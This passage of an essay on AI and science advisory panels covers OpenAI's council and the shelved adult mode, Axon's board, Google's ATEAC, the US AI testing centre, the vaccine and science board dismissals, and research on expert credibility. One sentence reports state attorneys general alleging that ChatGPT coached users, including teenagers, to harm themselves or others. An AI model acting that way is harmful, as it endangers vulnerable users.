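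On 14 October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman posted on X that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December (Butts, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT will soon allow ‘erotica’ for adults in major policy shift*). Multiple people told Semafor that the remark was unplanned and had surprised the company's own press team (*OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT*, 2025). If so, the council probably had no advance notice either.

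The council met OpenAI's representatives in January 2026 for an update on the feature, by then known as "adult mode". Members had already expressed strong reservations, but OpenAI told them it was going ahead anyway. The members were furious and objected unanimously. They warned that erotic chat could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors could find ways to reach it. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The fullest account of the meeting is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*.

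OpenAI had by then moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, and in early March it postponed the feature again. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users but still believed in "the principle of treating adults like adults", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Later that month OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before making any product decision.

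OpenAI had not revived the plan by early September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the company had set no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. Reviving it would be riskier now that the attorneys general of eight US states have sued OpenAI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that they sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

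The council has also shrunk. In June 2026, OpenAI's page about it listed six members and no longer included Sara Johansen of Stanford or Andrew Przybylski of Oxford. It gave no reason for the change. Johansen probably left to join the company, since its *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) names her as head of mental health and well-being product policy. Her expertise may well have more influence there, but the council lost an independent member.

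### Which of the objections were factual?

The council's warning about minors was a factual claim that OpenAI could test. The Journal's sources said the company's age-prediction system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. Roughly 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults. Only a small share of them would have looked for erotic chat, but that could still be a large number of teenagers.

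That 12% depends partly on how much confidence OpenAI chooses to require before it treats a user as an adult. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it would give the under-18 version to anyone whose age it couldn't confidently confirm. Requiring more confidence would keep out more teenagers, but also more adults, who would then have to prove their age. Some adults were already complaining that ChatGPT had taken them for teenagers. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many adults it is acceptable to inconvenience to avoid exposing one child, which is the problem of inductive risk again.

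It is also unclear whether age prediction alone would have unlocked the feature. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) says OpenAI relied on prediction instead of hard identity checks, but Business Today (2026) says users would probably have had to verify that they were over 18. With an identity check, the 12% would matter much less. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be foolproof. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the industry's usual error rate is low enough for this purpose.

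The warning about dependence was also a factual claim, but much harder to test. OpenAI's staff had listed similar risks in internal documents: compulsive use, overreliance on the chatbot, a drift towards more extreme content, and less time for relationships offline. The company answered that it trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and that it planned to monitor long-term effects. It could run a trial in which some verified adults got the feature and others didn't, and compare their loneliness and hours of use. A few months might be enough to detect compulsive use, but suicide is too rare for a trial of ordinary size to detect a change. Monitoring after a launch would detect harm only once people had suffered it. OpenAI shelved the feature until it had done more research, in effect conceding that it couldn't yet rule out what the council feared.

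OpenAI's main argument for allowing erotic chat, that it should "treat adult users like adults", is a claim about values. Altman wrote that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to R-rated films, according to Fortune (2025). Some employees worried that banning erotic chat rested on the same logic that had once justified bans on LGBT content. A psychologist can estimate how many adults would become dependent on a chatbot, but that estimate doesn't settle whether adults should be free to take the risk, as they are with alcohol.

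But the principle does not justify a system that lets in many children. It also assumes that adults can stop when they want to, which is part of what the council doubted. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to like the principle, since Altman had suggested that explicit content would increase growth and revenue.

Nobody has published the council's advice, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was about values. If OpenAI had built a perfect age check, members who cared mainly about minors might have dropped their objection. Others might still have opposed erotic chat for adults who knew the risks and wanted it, which is an objection about values. The council could have clarified this in a one-page statement.

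### Did the council stop adult mode?

The council got the outcome it wanted, but its advice was probably not the main reason. OpenAI told the council in January that it was going ahead despite the objections, and changed its plans only in March, when it had several other reasons to do so.

One reason for OpenAI's retreat from erotica was technical. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios, such as incest and bestiality, that were hard to filter out, The Next Web reports. Some investors also asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside", an objection that The Next Web thinks may have been decisive. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) counts the decision as the company's third retreat from a consumer product in days, after it closed its video app Sora and cut back its shopping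 feature. Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar whom Axios quotes, saw "a pure business decision" by a company that didn't want to alarm potential investors.

Employees objected as well. According to Business Today, a former senior employee said they left partly because of the issue. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, opposed the feature, and OpenAI later fired her. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that the company said it fired her over a sex discrimination allegation, which she denies, and not over her opposition.

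Some evidence suggests that the council mattered too. The Journal published the council's objection in March, after the second delay and before OpenAI shelved the plan, so investors worried about the company's reputation had just seen "sexy suicide coach" in a national newspaper. OpenAI's stated reason for waiting, the need for research on emotional attachment, is also much closer to the council's warning than to the investors' complaint. But the company's own staff had raised the same concern, so the stated reason doesn't show whose advice persuaded OpenAI.

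The council probably had some influence, mostly after its advice leaked. If adult mode had been easy to build and very profitable, I doubt that eight unanimous advisers would have stopped it.

### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, an American company that sells Taser stun weapons and body cameras to police forces, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 with members from computer science, law, policing and civil liberties. The board's advice was not binding, but the board could publish reports under its own name.

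At first, Axon followed its advisory board's advice. In June 2019 the board advised the company not to put face recognition on body cameras, because the technology was not reliable enough and worked less well for some racial groups than for others. Axon agreed not to sell it at that time.

Axon later asked the board about a small trial of drones that could fire a Taser. Police would use them only where a drone might spare an officer from firing a gun. The case for the trial was that people are more likely to survive a Taser than a bullet. The case against it was that officers might use force more often once they could do so remotely and at no risk to themselves. After about a year of discussion, the board voted 8–4 against the trial in May 2022.

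On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company had begun developing a Taser drone to stop mass shootings. The plan now included drones stationed in schools and live access to security cameras, neither of which was in the proposal the board had voted on. Axon had told the board about the announcement only that week, and members had asked it to wait. The same day, the board published a statement disclosing the vote. It said members disagreed about police drones but were all concerned about how Axon had handled this one.

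Axon paused the project on 5 June. The next day, nine of the board's 12 members announced their resignations, writing that the company had seemed to many of them to be trading on the shootings in Uvalde and Buffalo. Smith said it was unfortunate that they had left before Axon could address their technical questions. He also said he had meant to start a public discussion, not announce a launch.

Smith was entitled to a public discussion, and a company may reasonably rethink a proposal after a massacre. But a working drone was still years away, so waiting a few weeks for the board's view of the new plan would not have left any school less safe. The number of resignations suggests that the process mattered more to board members than the product did. If all 12 members voted, at least one of the nine who resigned had supported the trial.

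Axon described the drone as paused, not cancelled, and in 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a maker of small drones that police fly inside buildings. Axon has since returned to face recognition too. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list, the Associated Press reported. Axon called the test early-stage field research. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had led the old board, objected that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or outside vetting.

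Face recognition had improved since 2019, so Axon had good reason to reconsider the question. But most of the people who had said what standards it should meet before police used it were no longer there to check whether it met them.

### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. They were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning, and to publish a report on their discussions, but Google would still make its own decisions.

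The dispute was over Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. James had opposed the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination against gay and transgender people, and criticised transgender rights on Twitter. Another member, privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, turned down his seat on 30 March. Two days later Google employees published a petition to remove James, and more than 2,000 of them signed it. According to the petition, the person responsible for the appointment had defended it as a way to ensure "diversity of thought".

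On 4 April Google closed the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment". The company said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

There was a reasonable case for appointing James. Google's systems affect conservatives as much as anyone, and Republicans in Congress had been accusing the company of political bias. Tens of millions of Americans shared her views, and a council of academics who mostly agreed with Google's staff would have struggled to persuade them that it was fair. James had also run the US government's personnel agency, so she knew something about how large institutions hire and manage people, one of the areas where unfair software can do the most harm.

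The petition argued that Google was endorsing James's views by appointing her. This is the weaker argument against her, because by that reasoning no company could appoint a panel whose members disagree about anything important. The employees had a stronger argument based on the council's subject. Face recognition makes more mistakes with transgender people, and the council would have had to say how much those mistakes matter. James had campaigned against legal protection for transgender people, and the council had no member from a transgender or civil rights organisation to answer her. She also had no background in AI, so she could add little on the technical questions.

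I think Google's main mistake was never deciding what kind of body it wanted. For an expert panel, it could have looked for a conservative who had studied technology policy. James was a plausible member of a panel meant to represent the public's values, but such a panel also needed members from the groups most likely to lose out if her views prevailed, and Google needed to explain how it had chosen everyone. As in the rules on balanced membership, a variety of opinions doesn't make up for a lack of relevant knowledge.

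After the petition, Google had no good option. Removing James would confirm the complaint that it shut out conservatives, but if it kept her, other members might leave and thousands of its own employees would distrust whatever the council said. In a blog post called *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson regretted the decision to close the council. People on both sides of the argument lost out, since the council never got to discuss face recognition.

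### Timing and publicity

The three disputes differ most in when the advisers had their say and how the public heard about it.

| | OpenAI's council | Axon's board | Google's council |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the company seek advice? | After announcing the plan | Before deciding on a limited trial, but only days before announcing the school version | Never; the council did not meet |
| How did the dispute become public? | Through anonymous sources, about two months after the meeting | Through the board's own statement, on the day of the announcement | Through a staff petition |
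| Could the panel publish? | OpenAI promised no such right | Yes | Google promised a report |
| What did members do? | At least six of the eight were still listed in June 2026 | Nine of 12 resigned | One turned down his seat |
| What happened next? | OpenAI shelved the feature | Axon paused the drone | Google closed the council |

Advisers have less influence once a chief executive has announced a product, because following their advice would then mean retreating in public. Altman put the council in this position on its first day. Axon's later conduct is harder to excuse because it had consulted its board at the right time on the limited trial, so it evidently knew how to do so.

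The right to publish also made a large difference. Within hours of Axon's announcement, anyone could read that the board had voted 8–4 against a narrower plan and had not been able to review the wider one. Axon paused the project three days later. OpenAI's council had no comparable outlet, so its objection reached the public late and without its reasons. Most people heard only one member's most quotable phrase. This was unfair to the council, whose argument was presumably more careful, and to OpenAI, which could not answer an unpublished document.

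However, publicity doesn't always help a panel. Google published the names of its panel's members before they had done any work, so the public argument was entirely about who they were. A panel that has already produced some useful advice is harder to dismiss because of its membership. Axon's board could point to its work on face recognition by the time of the drone dispute.

### Resignation as a sanction

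OpenAI's founding documents give unhappy council members few options besides resigning or talking to reporters. At Axon, members could publish a statement before resigning, and they did. The pause came before the nine resignations became public, so the public resignations can't have caused it, although Axon may have known they were coming. The board's statement and the wider outcry probably contributed at least as much as the resignations.

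The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains why threatening to resign is often more useful than resigning. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain, and their complaints carry more weight when the organisation fears they will leave. Once they have left, they can no longer complain from the inside.

Resigning also tends to remove the members most willing to object, and the company can then choose replacements who are easier to work with. After the nine left Axon's board, only three members remained, and the company set up a different advisory group. Resignations have a poor record of reversing government decisions too. The three advisers who left over aducanumab did not get its approval withdrawn, and cannabis stayed in class B after members of Britain's drugs council resigned over David Nutt's dismissal.

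Still, members of a secret panel can easily overlook that staying lends their reputations to the company's decisions, including those they oppose. Parents may trust ChatGPT a little more because a Harvard psychologist advises OpenAI on well-being. If the company had launched adult mode in January and nobody had leaked the council's view, the members' names would have reassured people about a product that every one of them opposed. An adviser can defend staying only if they have a realistic chance of changing the next decision.

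Panel members with a right to publish can say publicly that they advised against a product, and explain why, without resigning. The best time to ask for that right is before they accept the appointment, while the company still wants to announce their names.

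## How a panel's credibility is attacked and defended

Once a panel publishes its advice, opponents can attack either the evidence or the panel. Attacking the panel is often easier, since far more people can follow an argument about who paid whom than one about how testers graded a biology task.

A scientist's employer or past errors matter to people who can't check the science themselves, so attacking a panel's credibility isn't always a way of dodging the evidence. But such criticism can only give a reason to doubt the panel's finding, because a biased panel may still be right.

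### Five targets

| Target | Fair criticism | Avoids the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A member's ties | Names a current tie that bears on this finding | Names no particular tie, or objects only to the other side's |
| A member's beliefs | Shows that nobody on the panel holds the main rival view | Treats any firm opinion as a disqualification |
| The mandate | Shows that the panel answered a question nobody gave it, or presented a value judgement as science | Objects to an unwelcome answer to a question the panel was given |
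| The method | Identifies an error or hidden choice that could change the result | Uses a small slip to reject everything, or demands certainty that no method could provide |
| The panel's existence | Shows that another body does the work better, or that elected people should do it | Closes the panel and leaves nobody to do the work |

A rough test of a complaint about a panel is whether the critic would make it if the panel had reached the opposite conclusion. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, barred scientists with agency research grants from its advisory committees. Grants are a financial tie, but the rule didn't bar people who worked for the companies the agency regulates. A federal court struck it down in 2020 because the agency had not explained why it was needed.

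Critics of a panel's method can be right about an error and still conclude too much from it. In 2007 the UN's climate panel wrote that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date was badly wrong, and the panel had taken it from a campaign group's report. It admitted the mistake in 2010, and an outside review of its procedures followed. The criticism was useful, but some critics also used the error to dismiss the panel's conclusion that people are warming the climate, which rested on separate evidence.

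### Christiano and Burns

Two disputes over who should run the US government's AI testing centre show how critics attack a person's credibility by pointing to their beliefs or ties. The centre is a government office, not an advisory panel, but its findings have the same credibility problem.

In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent body, were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. Its anonymous sources feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise NIST's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, appointed Christiano head of AI safety the following month.

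Christiano was plainly qualified. He had helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and had founded the research group whose testing team became METR. He had also said in 2023 that he saw a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people. Staff could reasonably worry that someone with that view would prioritize testing for catastrophes over testing for discrimination or fraud. That worry is a good reason to give other people a say in the agenda, but it does little to justify keeping Christiano out. Anyone who knows the field well enough to run the tests will have some estimate of the danger, and a very low estimate could distort the agenda just as much.

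The centre, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gained and lost another director, Collin Burns, within days in April 2026. Burns had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic. Accounts of his departure differ. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. Mitchell quotes a department official who thanked Burns and said the department had "decided to move in a different direction". MeriTalk relays a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

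If the Post is right, one version of the objection is reasonable, because Burns would have been testing a recent employer's models and might have held shares in the company. The usual remedies are to sell the shares and stay out of decisions about that company.

The context makes the conflict-of-interest explanation less convincing. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk. The administration had also filled its two top AI policy jobs with venture capitalists, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, so it did not treat ties to the technology industry as disqualifying in general. There is no public account of anyone offering Burns the chance to recuse himself. Fall, whose background was in government science, left after three months, and the centre has had only an acting director since.

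### The testing centre stops publishing

The centre had been publishing evaluations of AI models, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. On 2 June President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

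Security is a sound reason for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a power company's network could help somebody do it. Senator Budd accepted this, praised the NSA's expertise and asked only that the centre's research be published "to the extent possible". He wanted it published because outside researchers build on the centre's results, and businesses had used its work on DeepSeek to avoid insecure models.

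In the autumn the centre also moved closer to the president. Its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Supporters of the change argue that it could bring prominence and perhaps money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A small office has little influence if senior officials ignore it, even if it is independent.

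Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press did not report any case of this, and the White House didn't answer its specific questions about the centre. But such a case is hard to discover when the centre doesn't publish its results. When it did publish, a company that disliked a result had to dispute it publicly. Readers now can't tell whether the centre found a model safe, found it dangerous or never tested it.

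The government could publish which models the centre tested, what kinds of harm it tested for, and whether each model passed, while keeping the dangerous details, the methods of attack, secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

### What the UN vote was about

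Governments that objected to the UN's AI panel in February 2026 had several different complaints, which the 117 to 2 vote does not show. The United States attacked the mandate, calling the panel, and the yearly dialogue to which it reports, a "significant overreach". Its representative wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US diplomat Lauren Lovelace added that AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate", that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies, and that the panel's selection had been "non-transparent", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

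The panel can't set rules, so the complaint about dictating policy applies more to the dialogue, where governments discuss what to do with the panel's findings. A critic who alleges authoritarian influence would need to show how China's two members could steer the rest. The complaint about selection is the strongest of the three, because knowing which UN bodies reviewed the candidates doesn't explain why they preferred these 40 to the other applicants. But a government that cared mainly about selection could have asked for the reasons and still supported the panel.

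Ukraine backed the panel's creation but abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said that, on the available information, Neznamov had close links to Russian state institutions and a role in managing a leading state-owned bank. A panel should welcome this sort of criticism because it concerns a specific person and a tie that others can check. The obvious remedy is for Neznamov to publish a declaration of interests and step aside where the tie matters. The tie is no less real because Ukraine is at war with Russia and would probably have objected to almost any Russian nominee.

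The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name without withholding support from the other 39. Mexico's representative regretted this voting format.

Britain voted for the panel and said its members should defend their credibility by agreeing on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and then publishing them. Five months later, researchers at Umeå University were still asking the panel to publish its method.

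### Why Kennedy dismissed the vaccine advisers

When Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 US vaccine advisers on 9 June 2025, he gave his reasons in a Wall Street Journal article, which the health department (HHS) republished. His main objection was to members' conflicts of interest. A congressional investigation in 2000 had found weak enforcement of conflict-of-interest rules. Four of the eight members who voted in 1997 on guidelines for Rotashield, a rotavirus vaccine that its maker later withdrew for safety reasons, had ties to companies developing rival vaccines. A 2009 inspector general's report found omissions in 97% of members' disclosure forms. Kennedy also called the committee a "rubber stamp" and said it had never recommended against a vaccine.

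The historical complaints were serious but were poor evidence about the people Kennedy dismissed. The inspector general had looked at advisers across the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), not just the vaccine committee, and an incomplete form does not prove a conflict. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025 that the share of the committee's members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Kennedy wrote that most members had received substantial drug company funding, but the department's statement "did not detail any conflicts seen in the current members", according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements*.

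The claim that the committee was a rubber stamp was wrong. It withdrew its recommendation of Rotashield in 1999, and in 2016 it advised against a nasal flu vaccine that had stopped working well.

HHS (2025) gave another reason, unrelated to conflicts of interest. The Biden administration had appointed 13 of the 17 members in 2024, so the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. The complaint about timing is fair, because an elected government has some claim to choose its own advisers and a departing one shouldn't fill most of the seats. But it concerns control of the panel, and it would have applied equally if none of the 17 members had conflicts of interest.

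Democrats have dismissed whole committees too. In 2021 Michael Regan, Joe Biden's head of the Environmental Protection Agency, removed every member of two of the agency's science committees, saying the previous administration had compromised their integrity. Each dismissal makes the next easier to justify, since the incoming official can say the outgoing side chose the members for their politics.

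### What the courts did about it

In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued on 16 March 2026, Murphy (2026) examined how Kennedy had replaced the 17 advisers he dismissed, but did not reinstate them. Choosing members had normally taken about two years, with a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy announced the first new members two days after removing the old ones. Even if the search had begun on the day he took office, it would have lasted less than four months.

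The order blocked the 13 appointees under the balance rule and suspended every vote the new committee had taken, including one to stop recommending a hepatitis B dose at birth for all babies. The ruling was preliminary, and Murphy called the question of irreparable harm "a close call".

Cyprus Mail reports that the government appealed only against the block on the appointees. So the suspension of the votes stands for now, whatever the appeal court decides about the appointees.

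Defending the committee's standards has left some patients paying for a new vaccine themselves. According to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*, the FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over in August 2026, but no lawful committee existed to recommend it, so private insurers don't have to cover it. Older recommendations remain in force, so most people can still get an ordinary flu shot free.

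Doctors' organisations have issued their own advice. When the American Academy of Pediatrics published a vaccine schedule in August 2025, Kennedy called it "corporate-friendly" and warned that doctors who departed from the official list might lose legal protection. An attack on one panel's credibility can leave the public with several rival authorities, each accusing the others of bias.

### The National Science Board

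On 24 April 2026, the Trump administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which helps set policy for the National Science Foundation and advises the president and Congress. An email sent on Trump's behalf told them that their positions were "terminated, effective immediately" (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation*).

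The White House at first gave no reason for the National Science Board firings. It later cited *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that limits the powers of officials whom the Senate has not confirmed. Congress had ended Senate confirmation for board members about a decade earlier, so the constitutional question had some basis. But in *Arthrex* the Court let a confirmed official review patent judges' decisions and did not require removing the judges. Julia Phillips, one of the dismissed board members, said the board already knew about the ruling and had taken care to describe its positions as recommendations (Taylor, 2026, *Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows*). Trump had appointed about a third of the members.

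The official reason for dismissing the National Science Board's members was a constitutional objection to the board's powers, not any mistake in its work. Some members suspected a different motive. They told Nature that the White House budget office had instructed the National Science Foundation's leaders to withhold spending details from the board, according to The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026). That doesn't prove why Trump dismissed them, but it suggests that the administration didn't want the board's scrutiny even before it raised the constitutional objection.

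Two months later the Supreme Court made it harder to protect such bodies by law. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, it held that Trump could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, although a statute prohibited this. An agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" need not fall under the rule, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). But the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, Mayer Brown (2026) notes, so the scope of this exception is not yet known.

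After the ruling, Congress can probably still protect the members of a purely advisory federal AI panel from dismissal. But if it also lets them block a model's release, they would be exercising executive power, and the president could presumably remove them at will. The ruling doesn't affect panels set up by companies, US states or international bodies.

### Experiments on whom people believe

Attacks on a panel work partly because people judge expertise by whether they like the conclusion. Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested this on 1,500 American adults in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011). They first measured each person's values, distinguishing "hierarchical individualists", who tend to respect established authority and dislike regulation, from "egalitarian communitarians", who tend to favour equality and collective action. Everyone then read about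 an invented author with excellent credentials. A randomly chosen half read that the author argued a risk was high, and the rest read that the author argued it was low.

In an experiment, when an author warned about climate change, 88% of egalitarian communitarians agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When the same author played down the risk, hierarchical individualists trusted the author more than egalitarian communitarians did. The experiment found similar patterns for nuclear waste and carrying concealed handguns.

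The credentials never changed, so better ones would not have solved this problem. But all three topics had divided Americans for years, and people may judge an expert on AI differently while they are still forming their opinions. Participants also judged a single author, not a panel. A panel whose members visibly disagree about politics might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

Many scientists assume that they will lose credibility if they say what should be done. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017) by showing 1,235 American adults one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. The statements ranged from a report of a recent finding to a call for a particular policy. Only a call to build more nuclear power plants reduced the scientist's credibility. A call to limit carbon emissions from coal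 plants did not, so the choice of policy mattered, but advocacy in itself did no detectable harm.

That is only partly reassuring, because each person read one short statement from someone they had never heard of, whereas opponents of a real panel would repeat its most provocative sentence for months.

Taking sides in an election seems to be much more damaging. *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, and in the summer of 2021 Floyd Jiuyun Zhang ran an experiment with 4,260 Americans, published as *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Some participants read about the endorsement, and others read about something unrelated to politics. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement reported much less trust in *Nature* and less trust in scientists in general. They also asked for fewer of *Nature*'s articles about vaccines, so the endorsement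 affected their behavior as well as their stated opinions. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement did little to change anyone's view of the candidates.

A newer study, *Politicized Scientists* (2024) by Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg, suggests that milder political signals also reduce a scientist's credibility. A representative sample of Americans rated invented academics whose social media posts varied in political leaning. They found the neutral academics most credible, and the more strongly the posts leaned either way, the less they trusted the academic and the research. Trust fell most among people on the opposite political side.

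Even so, a survey of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries, published by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues in 2025, found that 52% thought scientists should be more involved in making policy. An AI panel can probably recommend delaying a model without losing much trust. Members who campaign for a political candidate take a larger risk, both for themselves and for the panel.

### Does disclosure help?

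Disclosing interests is the most common defence, and the evidence for it is mixed. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that it can backfire. People in their experiment guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not enough, and ended up worse off.

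Readers can also distrust good work too much because of who funded it. Aaron Kesselheim, who later resigned from the FDA committee over aducanumab, led a 2012 experiment in which 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted a trial less if a drug company had paid for it, even when its design was just as rigorous. Their caution is sensible if industry funding predicts hidden flaws, but it also means that an honest panel loses some trust with each tie it discloses.

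Panels should still disclose their members' interests, because critics will do more damage if they discover a tie first. But disclosing a member's shares leaves readers to guess how much they matter, whereas selling the shares removes the problem.

Disclosing values is less common, but researchers have also tested its effects. In *Values in environmental research* (2017), Kevin Elliott and colleagues had people read about a scientist who was assessing bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. In some versions, the scientist first stated a value, such as giving priority to public health or to economic growth. Stating a value could lower the scientist's credibility, but less so if readers shared the value or if the conclusion went against it. Daniel Hicks and Emilio Lobato repeated the experiment with a larger sample in 2022 and did not find a general penalty for disclosure. The choice of value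 mattered more, and readers trusted a scientist who prioritized public health more than one who prioritized economic growth.

The finding about conclusions that go against a scientist's values is the most useful one for an AI panel. A member known to want faster AI development who still advises delay is hard to dismiss as biased. A panel can benefit from this only if it includes people with such views and makes those views public.

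### Criteria, methods and mandate

Fixing the criteria before the results arrive protects a panel against the charge that it changed them to reach the conclusion it wanted. People do change criteria this way, often without noticing. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. Participants tended to decide that the job required whatever strengths the man had. When they had to commit to the criteria before learning each candidate's strengths, the bias disappeared.

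The same could happen with a model that a company badly wants to release. In the pathogen example, the panel could write down before the test how large a difference between the groups' scores would count as dangerous. If the difference then exceeds that level, the company can't easily say the level was always too strict. If the panel discovers that its criterion was poor, it should report the result under both the old and the new criterion and explain the change.

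Publishing methods, such as grading rules, works differently because it helps critics find mistakes, as outsiders did with the glacier date. That is uncomfortable for the panel, but it also forces opponents who can't find a mistake to make a more specific objection than "biased". None of the experiments above tested whether publishing methods makes people trust a panel more, so the best argument for it is that it makes the panel's work easier to correct.

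A panel that stays within its mandate can answer a good-faith charge of overreach, but this offers little protection from a hostile official. The National Science Board was careful to give only recommendations, and the UN panel is forbidden to prescribe policy, yet both were accused of overreach. David Nutt lost the chair of Britain's drugs council for comments well within a scientist's expertise. Kotcher's results suggest that panels don't need to respond by avoiding recommendations altogether, and doing so would make them less useful.

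### Fixed terms and the duty to consult

Fixed terms protect members only if nobody can end them early. Six-year terms didn't protect the science board's members, and the vaccine advisers' terms became a reason to dismiss them. Staggered terms would give each new government some appointments soon after it takes office, which would weaken the complaint that its predecessor had locked it out of choosing members. Thirteen appointments in one year strengthened that complaint.

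Legal protection from removal is stronger but slow to enforce. The vaccine ruling came nine months after the dismissals, and by then the replacement committee had voted several times. A court can also suspend an unqualified panel much more easily than it can create a good one.

A law requiring the decision-maker to consult the panel may be more useful than one protecting its members' jobs. In May 2025, before dismissing any members, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children without consulting the committee. In January 2026 officials bypassed even the new committee and cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11. The government argued that the committee was a "purely advisory entity" and that Kennedy could act without its vote (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray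 after judge blocks changes*).

Murphy disagreed and suspended the January changes, partly because Congress had made the committee part of the process for setting vaccine schedules. The government did not appeal that part of the order. None of the company AI panels that lost a dispute had a comparable right.

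## Panel structures for questions on which values divide

A law can require officials to listen to a panel without settling how much of the answer the panel should supply when a question depends on values as well as evidence. Part of this problem is a very old question: if some people know better than others what a society should do, why not let them decide?

### Estlund's objection to rule by experts

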